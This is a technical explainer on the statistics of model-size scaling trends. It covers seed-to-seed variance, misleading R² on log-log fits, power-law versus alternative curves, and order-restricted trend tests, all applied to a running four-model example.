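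Fixing one source of randomness does little to reduce the noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter models in groups of five. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Giving every model in a series the same data order therefore leaves most of the variation in place.

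Wang's method for telling when τ matters is to compare pairs of models that differ only in their training seed. If retraining changed answers independently from question to question, the gains and losses would mostly cancel out, and the paired test would be significant in the usual 5% of comparisons. The rate was higher than 5% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, which means that some runs were better across many questions. It was lower than 5% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages. Item sampling error may therefore be enough for the error bar on some benchmarks, but a researcher can't assume this for a new one.

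### When runs fall into two groups

Scores from repeated training runs can form two separate clusters, so treating the variation as a modest spread around an average can be badly wrong. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found such clusters at many model sizes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models of several sizes on two artificial tasks, with 200 runs per size for addition and 250 for counting. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits or to count in sequences of up to length 30, and were then tested on longer cases. Some runs learned a method that worked on the longer cases, while others with the same data and settings mostly failed.

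The choice of seeds can change the shape of a scaling plot. For addition, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually with model size, but the most common score jumped suddenly once most runs succeeded. By selecting seeds, the researchers could produce a plot that accurately reported real models' scores and showed either a nearly straight line or a sudden breakthrough.

The clusters might have come from the scoring, which gave no credit for a partly correct answer. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used the model's largest loss on any single token of the correct answer, a measure that changes smoothly. The scores still formed clusters.

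Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so researchers started from trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset only the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. For each of 80 random resets, they trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU, the 0.5B models split into a group scoring near 0%, which failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5B models all scored around 25% or higher. A study with one run of each size could have found a large improvement or almost none, depending on which 0.5B model it used.

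The distribution of loss on MMLU also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), whereas the distribution of loss on the training text had a single smooth peak. A run can therefore have a normal-looking training loss without having learned a particular skill.

This experiment shows that clustering can happen in real language models, but not how often it affects released ones. The 80 copies shared almost all their original parameters, and they mainly had to relearn an answer format. Most of the PolyPythias runs behaved much more consistently. Clustering is probably a concern mainly for tasks that a model either can or can't do, and reported breakthroughs and reversals may often come from these tasks.

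In the counting task, average accuracy followed a U-shape as the networks became wider with their depth fixed. Yet among successful runs, meaning those with at least 50% accuracy, the average kept rising. The U came from the share of successful runs, which fell and then recovered. If q is that share, the overall average is

q × (average of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (average of failed runs).

Suppose that successful runs score 80%, 85% and 90% at three increasing model sizes, and that failed runs always score 10%. If 80%, 40% and 90% of runs succeed at those sizes, the overall averages are 66%, 40% and 82%. These averages form a deep U, even though the scores of successful runs improve at every step.

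Zhao and colleagues call the U-shape an artifact of the success rate. Under the definitions used here the U-shape is real, because θ(N) is the average over all runs, and that average falls and then rises. Their explanation still changes the practical conclusion, because the middle size is a risk for a developer who can train only one model but not for one who can train several and keep the best.

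In this example, single runs at the middle size would have a standard deviation of 37 points, so an error bar of 2.8 points from 300 questions would be almost useless for estimating θ(N). The standard deviation would also change with size, as it did in the same paper's grammar experiments, where three-layer models clustered around 70% while six-layer models mostly scored 100% but sometimes 0%. The counts of possible orders in the previous section assumed equal noise at every size, which is not true in these cases.

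### Nearby checkpoints as a cheap substitute

Most groups can't afford to retrain their models, but they may have saved checkpoints from the end of each run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied how much scores vary among such checkpoints. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points from lowest to highest. A paper that reports only the final checkpoint gives just one of those scores.

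They also trained ten 1B models with different starting parameters and ten with different data orders. Scores varied more between separate runs on the benchmarks where they also varied more between late checkpoints. The squared correlation, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, was 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order. This is good evidence that late checkpoints can identify unstable benchmarks without extra training. But the standard deviation across late checkpoints may not equal τ, because two quantities can be strongly correlated across benchmarks and still differ in size. Late checkpoints from one run also share the same starting parameters and data order, so their scores may all be far too low.

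Wang objects that variation between checkpoints or seeds on a fixed set of questions leaves out item sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions. Heineman and colleagues point out that error bars based on the questions miss noise from training. Both are right. In Heineman and colleagues' data, BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, has little item sampling error but a lot of variation between checkpoints.

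Averaging several late checkpoints removes some of the noise. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, judging by an average over 30 tasks. Averaging checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%. On some tasks, it helped more to measure the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of whether its answer was right. On MBPP, a programming test, this change raised the ratio of the spread between models to the noise between checkpoints from 2.0 to 41.8. A smoother measure can make a real trend much easier to detect, although accuracy may not follow the same trend as probability.

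### Which variance each claim needs

A claim about these checkpoints on these exact questions only has to account for randomness in the answers. This narrow claim makes sense when the questions are the goal, as with a list of unsolved problems. A claim about the same checkpoints on similar questions must also use the paired item sampling error, with a correction for grouped questions. In the running example, the gap between the smallest and largest models has a p-value of 0.003 under the assumed overlap in answers. That is good evidence that the 32B checkpoint is worse than the 0.5B one at this kind of question, at least with the prompt used.

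Testing the claim that "models trained this way get worse with size" also requires τ². The example study has no estimate of τ², so 0.003 is the wrong p-value for this claim. The exact test in the previous section, which allows for training luck, gave a p-value of 0.33. A researcher who wants a more powerful test could retrain some of the models to estimate τ, borrow a value from similar models on the same benchmark, or estimate the noise from the scatter around a fitted curve. Borrowing is risky for a new task, and the scatter includes both noise and any error in the assumed shape of the curve.

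A claim that the trend will continue in larger, untested models needs all of this plus an allowance for the curve changing direction outside the tested range. Repeating runs at the tested sizes doesn't provide that allowance. If Zhao and colleagues had stopped widening their counting models at the bottom of the U, they would have had 250 runs per size, narrow error bars, and clear inverse scaling, but the next few widths would have reversed the trend.

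## How far can a straight line on log-log axes be trusted?

If performance follows a power law, y = aN^(−α), then log y = log a − α log N, which is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. Researchers often fit such a line, read the exponent from its slope and extend the line to larger models. They usually measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. For a straight line, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation r.

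A fitted line can mislead if the scores have no trend and the line describes noise, or if they have a real trend that isn't a power law. In the second case, the line matches the tested sizes but gives poor forecasts beyond them. With few sizes, a high R² is only weak evidence against either problem.

### How often noise gives a high R²

If size has no effect and the noise in each plotted score is independent, normal and equally large at every size, the probability density of the correlation r across n sizes is proportional to (1 − r²)^((n−4)/2). With four sizes the exponent is zero, so all correlations between −1 and 1 are equally likely, and a nearly perfect line is as likely as almost no correlation. With three sizes, correlations near −1 and 1 are the most likely.

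The next table gives the chance that noise alone produces a high R², counting both upward and downward trends. The last column gives the R² that corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05.

| Sizes | R² above 0.5 | R² above 0.8 | R² above 0.9 | R² needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 29% | 11% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 18% | 4% | 1.4% | 0.77 |
| 6 | 12% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.66 |
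| 7 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.57 |
| 8 | 5% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.50 |

A rule such as "R² above 0.8" is therefore lenient with four sizes and strict with eight. R² also doesn't measure how large the trend is. Scores of 60.3%, 60.2%, 60.1% and 60.0% at evenly spaced sizes have an R² of 1.

In the running example, a line through the four accuracies has an R² of 0.70. Taking the logarithm of the accuracy or the error rate changes R² by less than 0.01. With four sizes, the two-sided p-value is 1 − |r|, which is 0.16 here. This is lower than the 0.33 from counting orders because the test also uses the distances between scores, but it assumes normally distributed noise with the same variance at every model size.

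The line's slope of −2.5 points per fourfold increase in size has a standard error of 1.16. The 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the slope, instead of the usual 1.96, because the noise is unknown and the fit has to estimate it from the scatter around the line with only two degrees of freedom (the number of scores minus the number of fitted parameters). The interval runs from −7.5 to +2.5 points, so it includes a substantial rise. The line's forecast of 52% for a 128-billion-parameter model has a 95% interval from 34% to 70%, even if the trend is straight.

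The standard deviation around the line is also very uncertain. The estimate is 2.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 16. Using the item sampling error instead would give a p-value of about 0.05 for the slope, but that p-value would only support a claim about these checkpoints.

### Choices that raise the rate

All these percentages assume that the researcher fixed the models, the axes and the curve before looking at the scores.

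Researchers often drop the smallest model, sometimes with good reason, since a tiny model may be unable to do the task at all. But deciding whether to drop it after seeing the fit makes false trends more likely. Suppose a researcher has four evenly spaced sizes and reports a trend if R² exceeds 0.8 either with all four or without the smallest. Pure noise would then produce a reported trend 32% of the time, compared with 11% if all four had to be included. With five sizes, the same choice raises the rate from 4% to at least 11%.

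In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) fitted log-log lines to the error of small language models on nine tasks, using up to eight model sizes and five runs of the final training stage per size. Leaving out the smallest models raised R² from 0.797 to 0.917 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, and from 0.763 to 0.849 on MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases. They suggest, plausibly, that some tasks need a minimum model size. But R² fell on six of the nine tasks, so a researcher who dropped the smallest models only where that raised R² would be selecting for straight lines. Ivgi and colleagues avoided this by reporting both values for every task.

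In the running example, dropping the smallest model lowers R² to 0.48. Dropping the 8B model as an outlier instead raises R² to 0.98. With only three points left, the p-value is still 0.08, even though the fit looks decisive on a plot. That p-value also doesn't account for having chosen which point to remove.

Switching to a linear size axis raises the example's R² from 0.70 to 0.81, mainly because the 32B model then sits far to the right of the others and has more influence on the line. With four sizes spaced like these, a researcher who tries both axes and keeps the better fit will get an R² above 0.8 from noise 17% of the time.

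Some researchers include embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, when they measure a model's size, and others leave them out. The choice matters most for small models, where embeddings make up a larger share of the parameters. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling papers, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) refitted published data under both conventions. For one set of models, leaving out the embedding parameters gave a substantially different scaling law, and the gap widened at large scales.

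The third choice is to add an offset, which makes the curve y = c + aN^(−α), so that it levels off at c. This often makes sense, because even a perfect model can't predict text without any loss. But the extra parameter makes it easier for the curve to fit noise. With four evenly spaced sizes, the chance of an R² above 0.8 rises from 11% to 21%, and to 31% if the curve may also steepen instead of levelling off. The best-fitting curve of this kind for the running example is almost flat at 60% for the first three models and then drops to 53%. Its R² is 0.82, but the evidence for a decline comes entirely from the largest model.

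### A real trend that is not a power law

Someone who only wants to claim that performance falls with size doesn't need to show that the trend follows a power law. The exact curve matters for forecasting and for arguing that one mechanism operates across the whole range.

A straight line on log-log axes can closely fit losses that do not follow a power law. For example, suppose five models, each ten times as large as the last, have losses of 4.0, 3.7, 3.4, 3.1 and 2.8. The loss falls by exactly 0.3 per step, so it is linear in log N, yet a straight line on log-log axes fits it with an R² of 0.997 and an exponent of about 0.039. The fit is so good because the losses span a factor of only 1.4, and over such a short range the logarithm of a number is almost a linear function of the number.

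The true losses lie below the fitted line at both ends and above it in the middle, but the largest miss is only 0.03. Across the repeated 300-million-parameter runs in the previous section, the standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008, so careful loss measurements might reveal the bend. If the five numbers were instead accuracies of 40%, 37%, 34%, 31% and 28%, the largest miss would be 0.3 points, and item sampling error on a 300-question benchmark is nearly ten times that.

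Both curves look right at the tested sizes but diverge outside them. After another thousandfold increase in size, the power law predicts a loss of 2.16 and the true line reaches 1.90.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the best-known warning against trusting straight lines. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions: a power law, an exponential and a log-normal (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve). All three samples looked roughly straight on log-log axes. They conclude that straightness is necessary but not sufficient for a power law. They add that a low R² can count against a power law, but a high R² is little evidence for one because other curves usually have a high R² too.

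"Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data" examined 24 data sets that people had described as power laws, including city populations and the severity of wars. The power law was both a good fit and clearly better supported than the alternatives only for the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*. In many other cases a power law was plausible, but so was a log-normal.

They studied how often values of different sizes occur, while a scaling plot relates one quantity to another. Some of their objections therefore don't carry over, such as the complaint that a fitted line may not be a valid probability distribution. Their objection to R² does carry over, as the five losses show, and so does their remedy of fitting competing curves and checking whether the data can distinguish them. The data can't always do this. With 100 observations, many more than a size series has, their method often failed to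 rule out the wrong distribution.

One rule of thumb accepts a power law only if the line stays roughly straight over at least two orders of magnitude on both axes. Loss can't meet that condition, even though model size can, because with an exponent of 0.039 a hundredfold fall in loss would require models about 10^51 times as large. Rejecting every scaling law for this reason would be too harsh, but the rule explains why R² is so uninformative here and why a power law for loss needs other support, such as a theory that predicts it or successful forecasts. The relation between body size and metabolic rate is much better supported, since it spans many orders of magnitude, from bacteria to whales, and has a theory behind it.

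Taking logs also changes how much each model affects the fit. Li and colleagues found it very common to convert a power law to a straight line before fitting it, but they advise against this because the logarithm exaggerates errors at small values. On a log scale, a half-point miss at an error rate of 2% counts about as much as a ten-point miss at 40%. If a benchmark has few questions, that half point may be one or two of the best model's answers. An alternative is to fit the curve to the original scores and weight each by its estimated noise, although this doesn't show which curve is right.

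### More parameters than the sizes can support

A power law with an offset has three parameters, so fitting it to four model sizes leaves one degree of freedom. With one degree of freedom, a 95% confidence interval extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of a parameter's estimate.

| Sizes | Multiplier for a straight line | Multiplier with an offset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | no estimate of the noise |
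| 4 | 4.30 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 3.18 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 2.57 |

For curves with an offset, these figures are approximate because the usual theory is exact only when the parameters enter linearly. The standard errors also grow, since changes in the offset and the exponent can compensate for each other. For example, a pure power law fits losses of 3.50, 3.00, 2.65 and 2.40 at tenfold steps in size with an R² of 0.99 and an exponent of 0.055. A curve with an offset of 1.79 and an exponent of 0.15 matches every loss to within 0.01. After another thousandfold increase in size, the first curve predicts a loss of 1.62 and the second 2.00. The second fits better, but this was almost certain because fitting three parameters to four points leaves only one degree of freedom.

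Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, used a curve with four parameters and collected enough data to support it. They compared two ways of training models on images and captions, using 15 model configurations and 11 amounts of training data. At each level of computing power they kept the lowest error and fitted

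L(C) = A(C + B)^(−α) + E,

where C is the computing power used in training and E is the error that would remain however large C became. With four sizes, this curve would have no degrees of freedom left. With five it would have one.

The researchers fitted the curve to runs below a chosen level of computing power and checked it against the larger ones. Adding points to the fit reduced the forecasting error and narrowed the intervals. For one large model, the curve predicted an accuracy of 79.6%, with an interval from 78.8% to 80.4%, and an earlier paper had measured 79.2%. Such a forecast is much stronger evidence than R², although the researchers point out that the earlier model had seen its training data about nine times, while their forecast assumed little repetition.

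Their curve has a form in which error always falls as computing power grows. That is reasonable for their purpose, but such a curve can't show a U-shape, however many points it is fitted to. Neither can a straight line. In Ivgi and colleagues' experiments, BoolQ had an R² of 0.749 even though its error did not fall steadily with size.

Ivgi and colleagues also tested whether R² predicted forecasting success. They extended each line to a model with 85 million parameters, larger than any used in the fit. On the four tasks with an R² above 0.95, the forecasts were within 3% of the measured score. On the other five, the forecasts were off by 1% to 17.5%. This supports their rule of relying on lines with an R² above 0.95, at least for models like theirs. BoolQ had the lowest R², but its forecast was off by only 1%, probably because its scores hardly changed with size, and a nearly flat curve is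 easy to forecast but hard to fit with a high R².

Few papers give readers enough information for such checks. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 45 fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted it and only 17 released their scores or checkpoints. Most did not test the law in any meaningful way. Among papers that reported how many data points they used to fit a law, the number ranged from four to several hundred.

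Li and colleagues then refitted laws to three sets of models, changing one decision at a time, to see how much training data a model of a given size should get. Two influential studies had disagreed on this. One had found that data should grow more slowly than model size, and the other that the two should grow at about the same rate. Fitting only models below about 100 million parameters changed the answer substantially. On some data, changing the fitting algorithm's starting values did too, because a five-parameter curve can have many nearly equivalent best fits. These laws have two inputs and are harder to fit than a line through one series of model sizes, but the sets also contained far more models. Li and colleagues recommend fitting fewer parameters at a time, but warn that no procedure guarantees a good fit.

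### Judging a trend by eye

Many papers fit no curve and just describe a plot as rising or falling. No study appears to have measured how often people see a nonexistent trend in a scaling plot of four to eight scores. Related experiments suggest that people are good at judging which way the points slope, but recognizing when a slope may be due to chance is a different skill.

In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics* (2023), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed 3,943 adults scatterplots for a tenth of a second each and asked whether the points went up or down. The plots had 6, 18, 38 or 66 points. Answers closely followed the t-value (the slope divided by its standard error), so people took account of the steepness, the noise and the number of points together. Six-year-olds and Namibian villagers with little or no schooling did the same, but less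 accurately.

That result doesn't show that judging by eye is reliable, because participants had to answer "up" or "down" even when the plot came from a flat line, so the experiment couldn't measure a false-positive rate. Most of them would probably have called the running example, which has a t-value of −2.2, a decline. Its four points do slope downward, but the p-value of 0.16 suggests that they aren't good evidence of a trend.

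A line already drawn through the points may make readers worse at judging the slope. Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Validation by Eye*, gave people scatterplots of 100 points. One group set the slope of a line with a slider, and another judged whether a line already on the plot was too steep, too flat or about right. The people who set the slope themselves were more accurate. Both groups favoured lines that were too steep, and adding a confidence band did not improve accuracy. Nobody has repeated the experiment with four points, but readers probably shouldn't trust their sense that a steep fitted line on a scaling plot looks right.

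The lineup protocol turns judgement by eye into a formal test. A researcher makes 19 plots from simulated data with no trend, hides the real plot among them, and asks someone who hasn't seen it to pick the plot that differs most. If the real data have no trend, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a single correct choice corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. More observers can give stronger evidence. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 observers picked the real plot, compared with about four expected from guessing. The p-value was 0.017 after adjusting for the observers all having seen the same set of plots.

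An ordinary test is easier than a lineup for a straight-line trend. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites experiments by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook in which lineups had about as much power as a t-test for a single predictor. Even so, they saw no need for a lineup where a standard test exists. Lineups are more useful when a researcher would have reported any striking shape, because the 19 noise plots contain their own rises, declines and U-shapes, and the real plot has to stand out from all of them.

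The noise plots must match the claim being tested. Adding only item sampling error to a flat line tests whether these checkpoints differ. Shuffling the real scores among the sizes also allows for run-to-run variation, but it works badly with very few models. Four scores can be ordered in only 24 ways, so more than half of these lineups would contain an exact copy of the real plot among the 19 noise plots.

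## How do order-restricted tests detect a rise or fall?

The rank tests described earlier can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/24 with four models. Tests that use the 300 answers behind each score can give smaller p-values. If the only noise comes from the choice of questions, we know roughly how far apart the scores of four equally good models should be, so we can check whether the observed scores are further apart.

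The usual test for differences between the sizes is a chi-square test of heterogeneity. It squares each score's distance from the overall accuracy, divides by the score's sampling variance and adds up the results. In the running example the total is 5.52, which gives a p-value of 0.14 with three degrees of freedom. But the result would be the same if the four scores came in any other order. An order-restricted test compares "no difference between sizes" with "differences in a stated order", here a decline. This gives it more power to detect a decline, because it isn't also looking for every other pattern.

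The calculations below start by assuming that each model answered its own random sample of 300 questions. Models in a size series normally answer the same questions, which changes the results considerably.

### Finding the best-fitting decline

Isotonic regression finds the sequence closest to the scores among all sequences that never reverse direction. For a decline, it chooses fitted values m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … ≥ m_k that minimize

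Σ nᵢ(pᵢ − mᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the accuracy of model i and nᵢ is its number of items. No curve is involved, and only the order of the sizes matters.

The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which needs only averages:

1. Start with the observed scores: 62, 58, 60, 53.
2. Find two neighbours in the wrong order. The 8B model's 60 is higher than the 2B model's 58.
3. Replace both with their joint accuracy, weighted by the number of items. Together they have 354 correct answers out of 600, or 59%.
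4. Check again, treating the pooled pair as one block. The sequence 62, 59, 59, 53 never rises, so the algorithm stops.

Pooling two models can require pooling an earlier one with them. If the 8B model had scored 69%, its average with the 2B model would have been 63.5%. That is higher than the smallest model's 62%, so all three would have been pooled at 63%. The result doesn't depend on which reversal one fixes first.

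The 2B and 8B models both have a fitted value of 59 because no declining sequence gets closer to the data. This doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

### Bartholomew's test

Bartholomew's test measures how far the fitted decline is from a flat line. Martin, Mata and Pardo (2018), in *Wald type and Phi-divergence based test-statistics for isotonic binomial proportions*, give its statistic for right-or-wrong data as

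X² = Σ nᵢ(mᵢ − p̄)² / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p̄ is the accuracy over all the answers, here 699 out of 1,200, or 58.25%. The fitted values differ from it by 3.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 5.25 points, so

X² = 300 × (0.0375² + 0.0075² + 0.0075² + 0.0525²) / 0.2432 = 5.27.

This is only slightly less than the ordinary statistic of 5.52, because pooling the middle pair removed very little variation. The test's advantage comes from the distribution used to judge the statistic. If the models are equally good, noise often produces scores that rise, and the best-fitting "decline" is then a flat line with a statistic of zero. A fit with ℓ distinct levels gives a statistic that behaves like a chi-square variable with ℓ − 1 degrees of freedom. Since ℓ depends on the noise, the statistic's distribution is a weighted mixture of these chi-square distributions, called chi-bar-square. For four equal groups, the weights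 are as follows.

| Distinct levels in the fit | Probability if there is no trend | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/24 | 0 (the statistic is zero) |
| 2 | 11/24 | 1 |
| 3 | 6/24 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/24 | 3 |

For almost any four different scores, isotonic regression that fits a decline will flatten six of the 24 possible orders completely, leave two levels in 11 and three levels in six, and change nothing in the one that already declines at every step. These counts, 6, 11, 6 and 1, are the coefficients, without their signs, of t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = t⁴ − 6t³ + 11t² − 6t. Drton and Klivans (2009) reprove this known result in *A Geometric Interpretation of the Characteristic Polynomial of Reflection Arrangements*.

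The p-value is then

11/24 × P(χ²₁ ≥ 5.27) + 6/24 × P(χ²₂ ≥ 5.27) + 1/24 × P(χ²₃ ≥ 5.27),

which comes to 0.034. The 5% critical value is about 4.53, compared with 7.81 for the ordinary test.

That p-value is one-sided. The two-sided p-value is 0.068, above the usual 0.05 cut-off, so the evidence is borderline even before accounting for random variation between training runs.

The weights change when the groups are unequal in size. Martin and colleagues analysed a study of maternal drinking and birth defects with 17,114, 14,502, 793 and 165 women in its four groups, for which the weights were 0.18, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.08. A more serious problem was that defects were rare, with only two cases in the heaviest-drinking group. As a result, statistics that should agree in large samples gave very different p-values. Bartholomew's version gave 0.009, the likelihood-ratio version gave 0.041, and three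 others gave about 0.17. A safety benchmark on which most models give almost no harmful answers has the same problem, and the choice of formula could determine whether a researcher finds a significant trend. This is much less of a problem in the running example, because its accuracies are near the middle of the range. Its likelihood-ratio statistic is 5.26.

### Tests that assume more about the shape

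The Cochran-Armitage test gives each size a number xᵢ and checks whether correct answers become more or less common as x increases. Its statistic is

z = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) / √(p̄(1 − p̄) Σ nᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where cᵢ is the number of correct answers. On a logarithmic axis the four sizes are evenly spaced, so the values of xᵢ − x̄ can be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The numerator is −37.5, the denominator is 19.1, and z is −1.96. The two-sided p-value is 0.050.

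Like R², this result depends on the choice of axis. With raw parameter counts instead of their logarithms, z is −2.12 and p is 0.034.

Martin and Mata (2014) explain in *An efficient asymptotic approach for testing monotone proportions* that the Cochran-Armitage test assumes some transformation of accuracy, such as the log-odds, is linear in x, and they recommend checking the fit first. They reanalysed a study of 5,545 people who had worked with asbestos, in which four Cochran-Armitage tests had all been significant, and found that the straight line did not fit in two of them. The poor fit rules out a linear trend on the log-odds scale but not a monotone one, since risk that rises and then levels off would also fail the check. In the running example, the line leaves about 1.7 of the heterogeneity statistic unexplained on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.43), so it passes the check, although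 300 items per model are too few to detect much curvature.

Hothorn (2020), in *Claiming trend in toxicological and pharmacological dose-response studies*, objects to the wide use of tests designed for linear trends, because researchers usually learn the shape of a response only from the experiment. With four model sizes, such a test loses a modest amount of power if the trend isn't linear. Suppose accuracy falls by nine points in total and each model answers 300 questions. The expected z is about −2.4 if the decline is steady and −2.1 if it all happens at the last step. With eight sizes, the figures are −2.9 and −1.7, so the test could easily miss a sudden drop at the largest model.

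The Jonckheere-Terpstra test uses only the order of the sizes. For every pair of sizes, it compares each answer from one with each answer from the other and counts how often the larger model's answer is better, with ties counting as half. This resembles the earlier count of rising and falling pairs, but the units are answers instead of models. When answers are only right or wrong and each model gives the same number of answers, the test reduces to a Cochran-Armitage test with evenly spaced sizes, so z is again −1.96. The two tests can differ when the outcome is a finer measure, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Both tests assume independent samples.

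Williams' test comes from toxicology, where researchers compare several doses with an untreated control group. The original combined isotonic estimates with a comparison against the control. *Similarity of multiple dose-response curves in interlaboratory studies in regulatory toxicology* (2020) calls that procedure complex and hard to generalize, and uses a newer version built from simple contrasts. With the smallest model as the control, there are three:

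- The 32B model is 9 points below the 0.5B model (z = −2.24).
- The 8B and 32B models average 5.5 points below it (z = −1.58).
- The three larger models average 5 points below it (z = −1.52).

The test takes the most extreme z and adjusts for making three correlated comparisons, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.023. Which contrast is strongest is also a clue to the shape of the trend. Here it is the one that involves only the largest model, whereas an early drop followed by a plateau would have favoured the third.

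Williams' test suits a series of model sizes less well than a drug trial. In a drug trial, the control group has a special role, and toxicologists can make it as large as they like. The smallest model has no special role, but its score enters all three contrasts, so a high score by chance on that one checkpoint can make performance appear to decline at every larger size.

### When all the models answer the same items

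Page's test is designed for repeated measurements. It treats each item as a subject and each model as a treatment, ranks the models within each item, and checks whether the ranks follow the predicted order. Because the ranking is done within items, differences in difficulty between items don't add noise. Items that all four models get right or all get wrong give no evidence about the order and drop out.

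For right-or-wrong answers, the version that corrects for ties has the same numerator as the Cochran-Armitage test, −37.5. Only the denominator changes. For each pair of models, count the questions on which exactly one is right, and let D be the sum of these counts over all pairs. With k models the denominator is

√(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × D / (k(k − 1))).

In the earlier example, the smallest and largest models were assumed to disagree on 87 questions. If every pair of models disagrees on about that many, D is about 522, the denominator is 14.7, and z is −2.54. The two-sided p-value falls from 0.050 to 0.011.

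Page's test assumes that, without a trend, every ranking within a question is equally likely. If models close in size agree more often than models far apart, as they may, the test overstates the evidence. Suppose neighbouring sizes disagree on about 60 questions, sizes two steps apart on 75, and the smallest and largest on 87. Page's z would be −2.8. A safer calculation computes a slope for each question by coding its four results as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, multiplying them by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and adding them up. The average slope divided by its standard error across questions is −2.5 here, and this calculation doesn't assume any particular pattern of agreement. If questions come in groups, Miller's correction for grouped questions applies to these slopes as well.

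Bartholomew's test can use shared items too. If all pairs of models disagree equally often, the fitted values and the weights stay the same, and only the variance changes. It falls from p̄(1 − p̄), or 0.243, to half the disagreement rate, or 0.145, which raises the statistic to about 8.8, with a one-sided p-value of 0.006.

If some pairs agree more than others, the simple averages and weights no longer apply. The general method estimates the variances and covariances of the four scores from the item-level results, then finds the declining sequence closest to the scores, using a distance that accounts for those variances and covariances. *Safe hypotheses testing with application to order restricted inference* (Davidov, 2026) describes how to get the weights by simulation. The simulation draws many sets of scores from a normal distribution with the same covariances and no trend, fits a monotone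 sequence to each set, and counts how often the fit has one, two, three or four levels.

The next table collects the results for the running example. The last two rows assume equal disagreement between all pairs.

| Test | What it assumes about the trend | Items | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterogeneity | nothing | separate | no direction | 0.14 |
| Bartholomew | a stated order | separate | 0.034 | 0.068 |
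| Cochran-Armitage | linear in the chosen x | separate | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Jonckheere-Terpstra | a stated order, with most power for steady trends | separate | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Williams | a stated order relative to the smallest model | separate | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Page | a stated order, with most power for steady trends | shared | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Bartholomew | a stated order | shared | 0.006 | 0.011 |

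Using the shared items affects the result far more than the choice of test does. A researcher should still choose the test before seeing the scores, because with separate items some tests give a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and others give one above it.

### Allowing for run-to-run variation

All these p-values concern the four checkpoints. Toxicologists face a closely similar situation when they test treated mice for damaged cells. A laboratory may score thousands of cells per mouse, but it doses the whole mouse, and cells from the same mouse resemble each other. Hothorn warns that pooling the cells usually underestimates the variance. In a size series, each checkpoint corresponds to a mouse and its answers to the cells, although toxicologists use several mice per dose.

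If the run-to-run standard deviation τ is known and is the same at every size, an analyst can correct for it by adding τ² to each score's sampling variance before dividing. With separate items, the sampling variance of one score is 0.2432/300, or 0.00081. A τ of 2 points adds 0.0004, which lowers Bartholomew's statistic from 5.27 to 3.53 and raises the p-value from 0.034 to about 0.08.

| τ, in points | One-sided p, separate items | One-sided p, shared items |
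|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.084 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Sharing items helps a lot when τ is small but hardly at all when it is large. A researcher who estimates τ from two or three repeated runs would need a larger critical value.

### Why rejecting equality does not establish a monotone trend

Bartholomew's test compares a flat line with a monotone trend, but the truth may be neither. Suppose the true accuracies at three sizes are 60%, 50% and 58%, which form a U-shape. The closest declining sequence is 60, 54, 54, and the closest rising sequence is 55, 55, 58. Neither is flat, so with enough items the test will reject equality in favour of whichever direction is being tested. With 3,000 items per model and scores equal to the true accuracies, the statistic would be 29 for a decline and 7.3 for a rise, both above the critical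 value of about 3.8 for three sizes. Two researchers with opposite hypotheses could therefore each run a correct test on the same models and report success.

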